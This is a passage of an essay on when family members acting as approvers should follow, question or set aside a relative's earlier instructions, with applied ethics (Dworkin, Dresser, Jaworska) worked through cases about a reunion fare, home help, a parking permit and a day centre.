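### A changed mind, a bad evening and an outdated rule

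On Thursday, the father texts, "Forget the reunion." His note included a small Ulysses clause, "I do want to go, whatever I say about it", so his daughter should ask him whether this is the usual grumbling or a decision. If he means it, she should turn down the fare, even if she thinks he will regret it.

Dworkin's argument doesn't support following the note, because the father is still autonomous and his earlier self has no special authority over him. The daughter doesn't need Dresser's or Jaworska's argument, since a capable man's present decision counts simply because he made it. Flynn observes that what looks to outsiders like a conflict between someone's will and preferences may just be a change of mind. Appel, a psychiatrist, warns that a short-lived frustration can make a patient's choice inconsistent with his lasting values. The daughter therefore has reason to check with her father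 once before letting a good fare expire, but she isn't entitled to overrule his answer.

If the principal's capacity comes and goes, the approver can often wait until it returns. Suppose the woman who wanted to visit her sister is usually clear-headed in the mornings. One evening, she tells the agent to cancel her home help because a stranger keeps coming into the house. Cancelling tomorrow would be no worse than cancelling tonight, so her son should hold the request and talk to her in the morning.

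Dworkin wouldn't let her earlier wishes decide this, because his threshold requires a much more general loss of capacity than a confused evening. Dresser's argument from identity fits even worse, since his mother would have to become a different person in the evening and herself again by morning. But Jaworska's argument does apply, because his mother is frightened and still cares about feeling safe at home. He should therefore ring her tonight, without changing the contract. If he has to act before she is thinking clearly again, he can go by what she has said on good mornings. If she has said different things on different mornings, he could suspend the visits for a week before cancelling them.

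An instruction can also go out of date while the person's wishes stay the same. Suppose the father told the agent to renew his parking permit every January, then sold his car in November. His earlier and present wishes don't conflict, so his daughter doesn't need a philosophical theory to choose between them. She should ask him about the renewal if the permit costs enough to justify a text. If she can't reach him, she should refuse it, because he no longer has a car to park.

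The decision is harder when the new fact is the illness itself. A woman who wrote at sixty that nobody should ever spend her money on a day centre may find at eighty that she enjoys the singing there. De Sabbata notes that following a directive may mean ignoring what someone has since learned from experience. She has new information, but her values may have changed too, so the dispute between Dworkin and Jaworska also applies here. Her son could approve a trial week and see whether she asks to go back.
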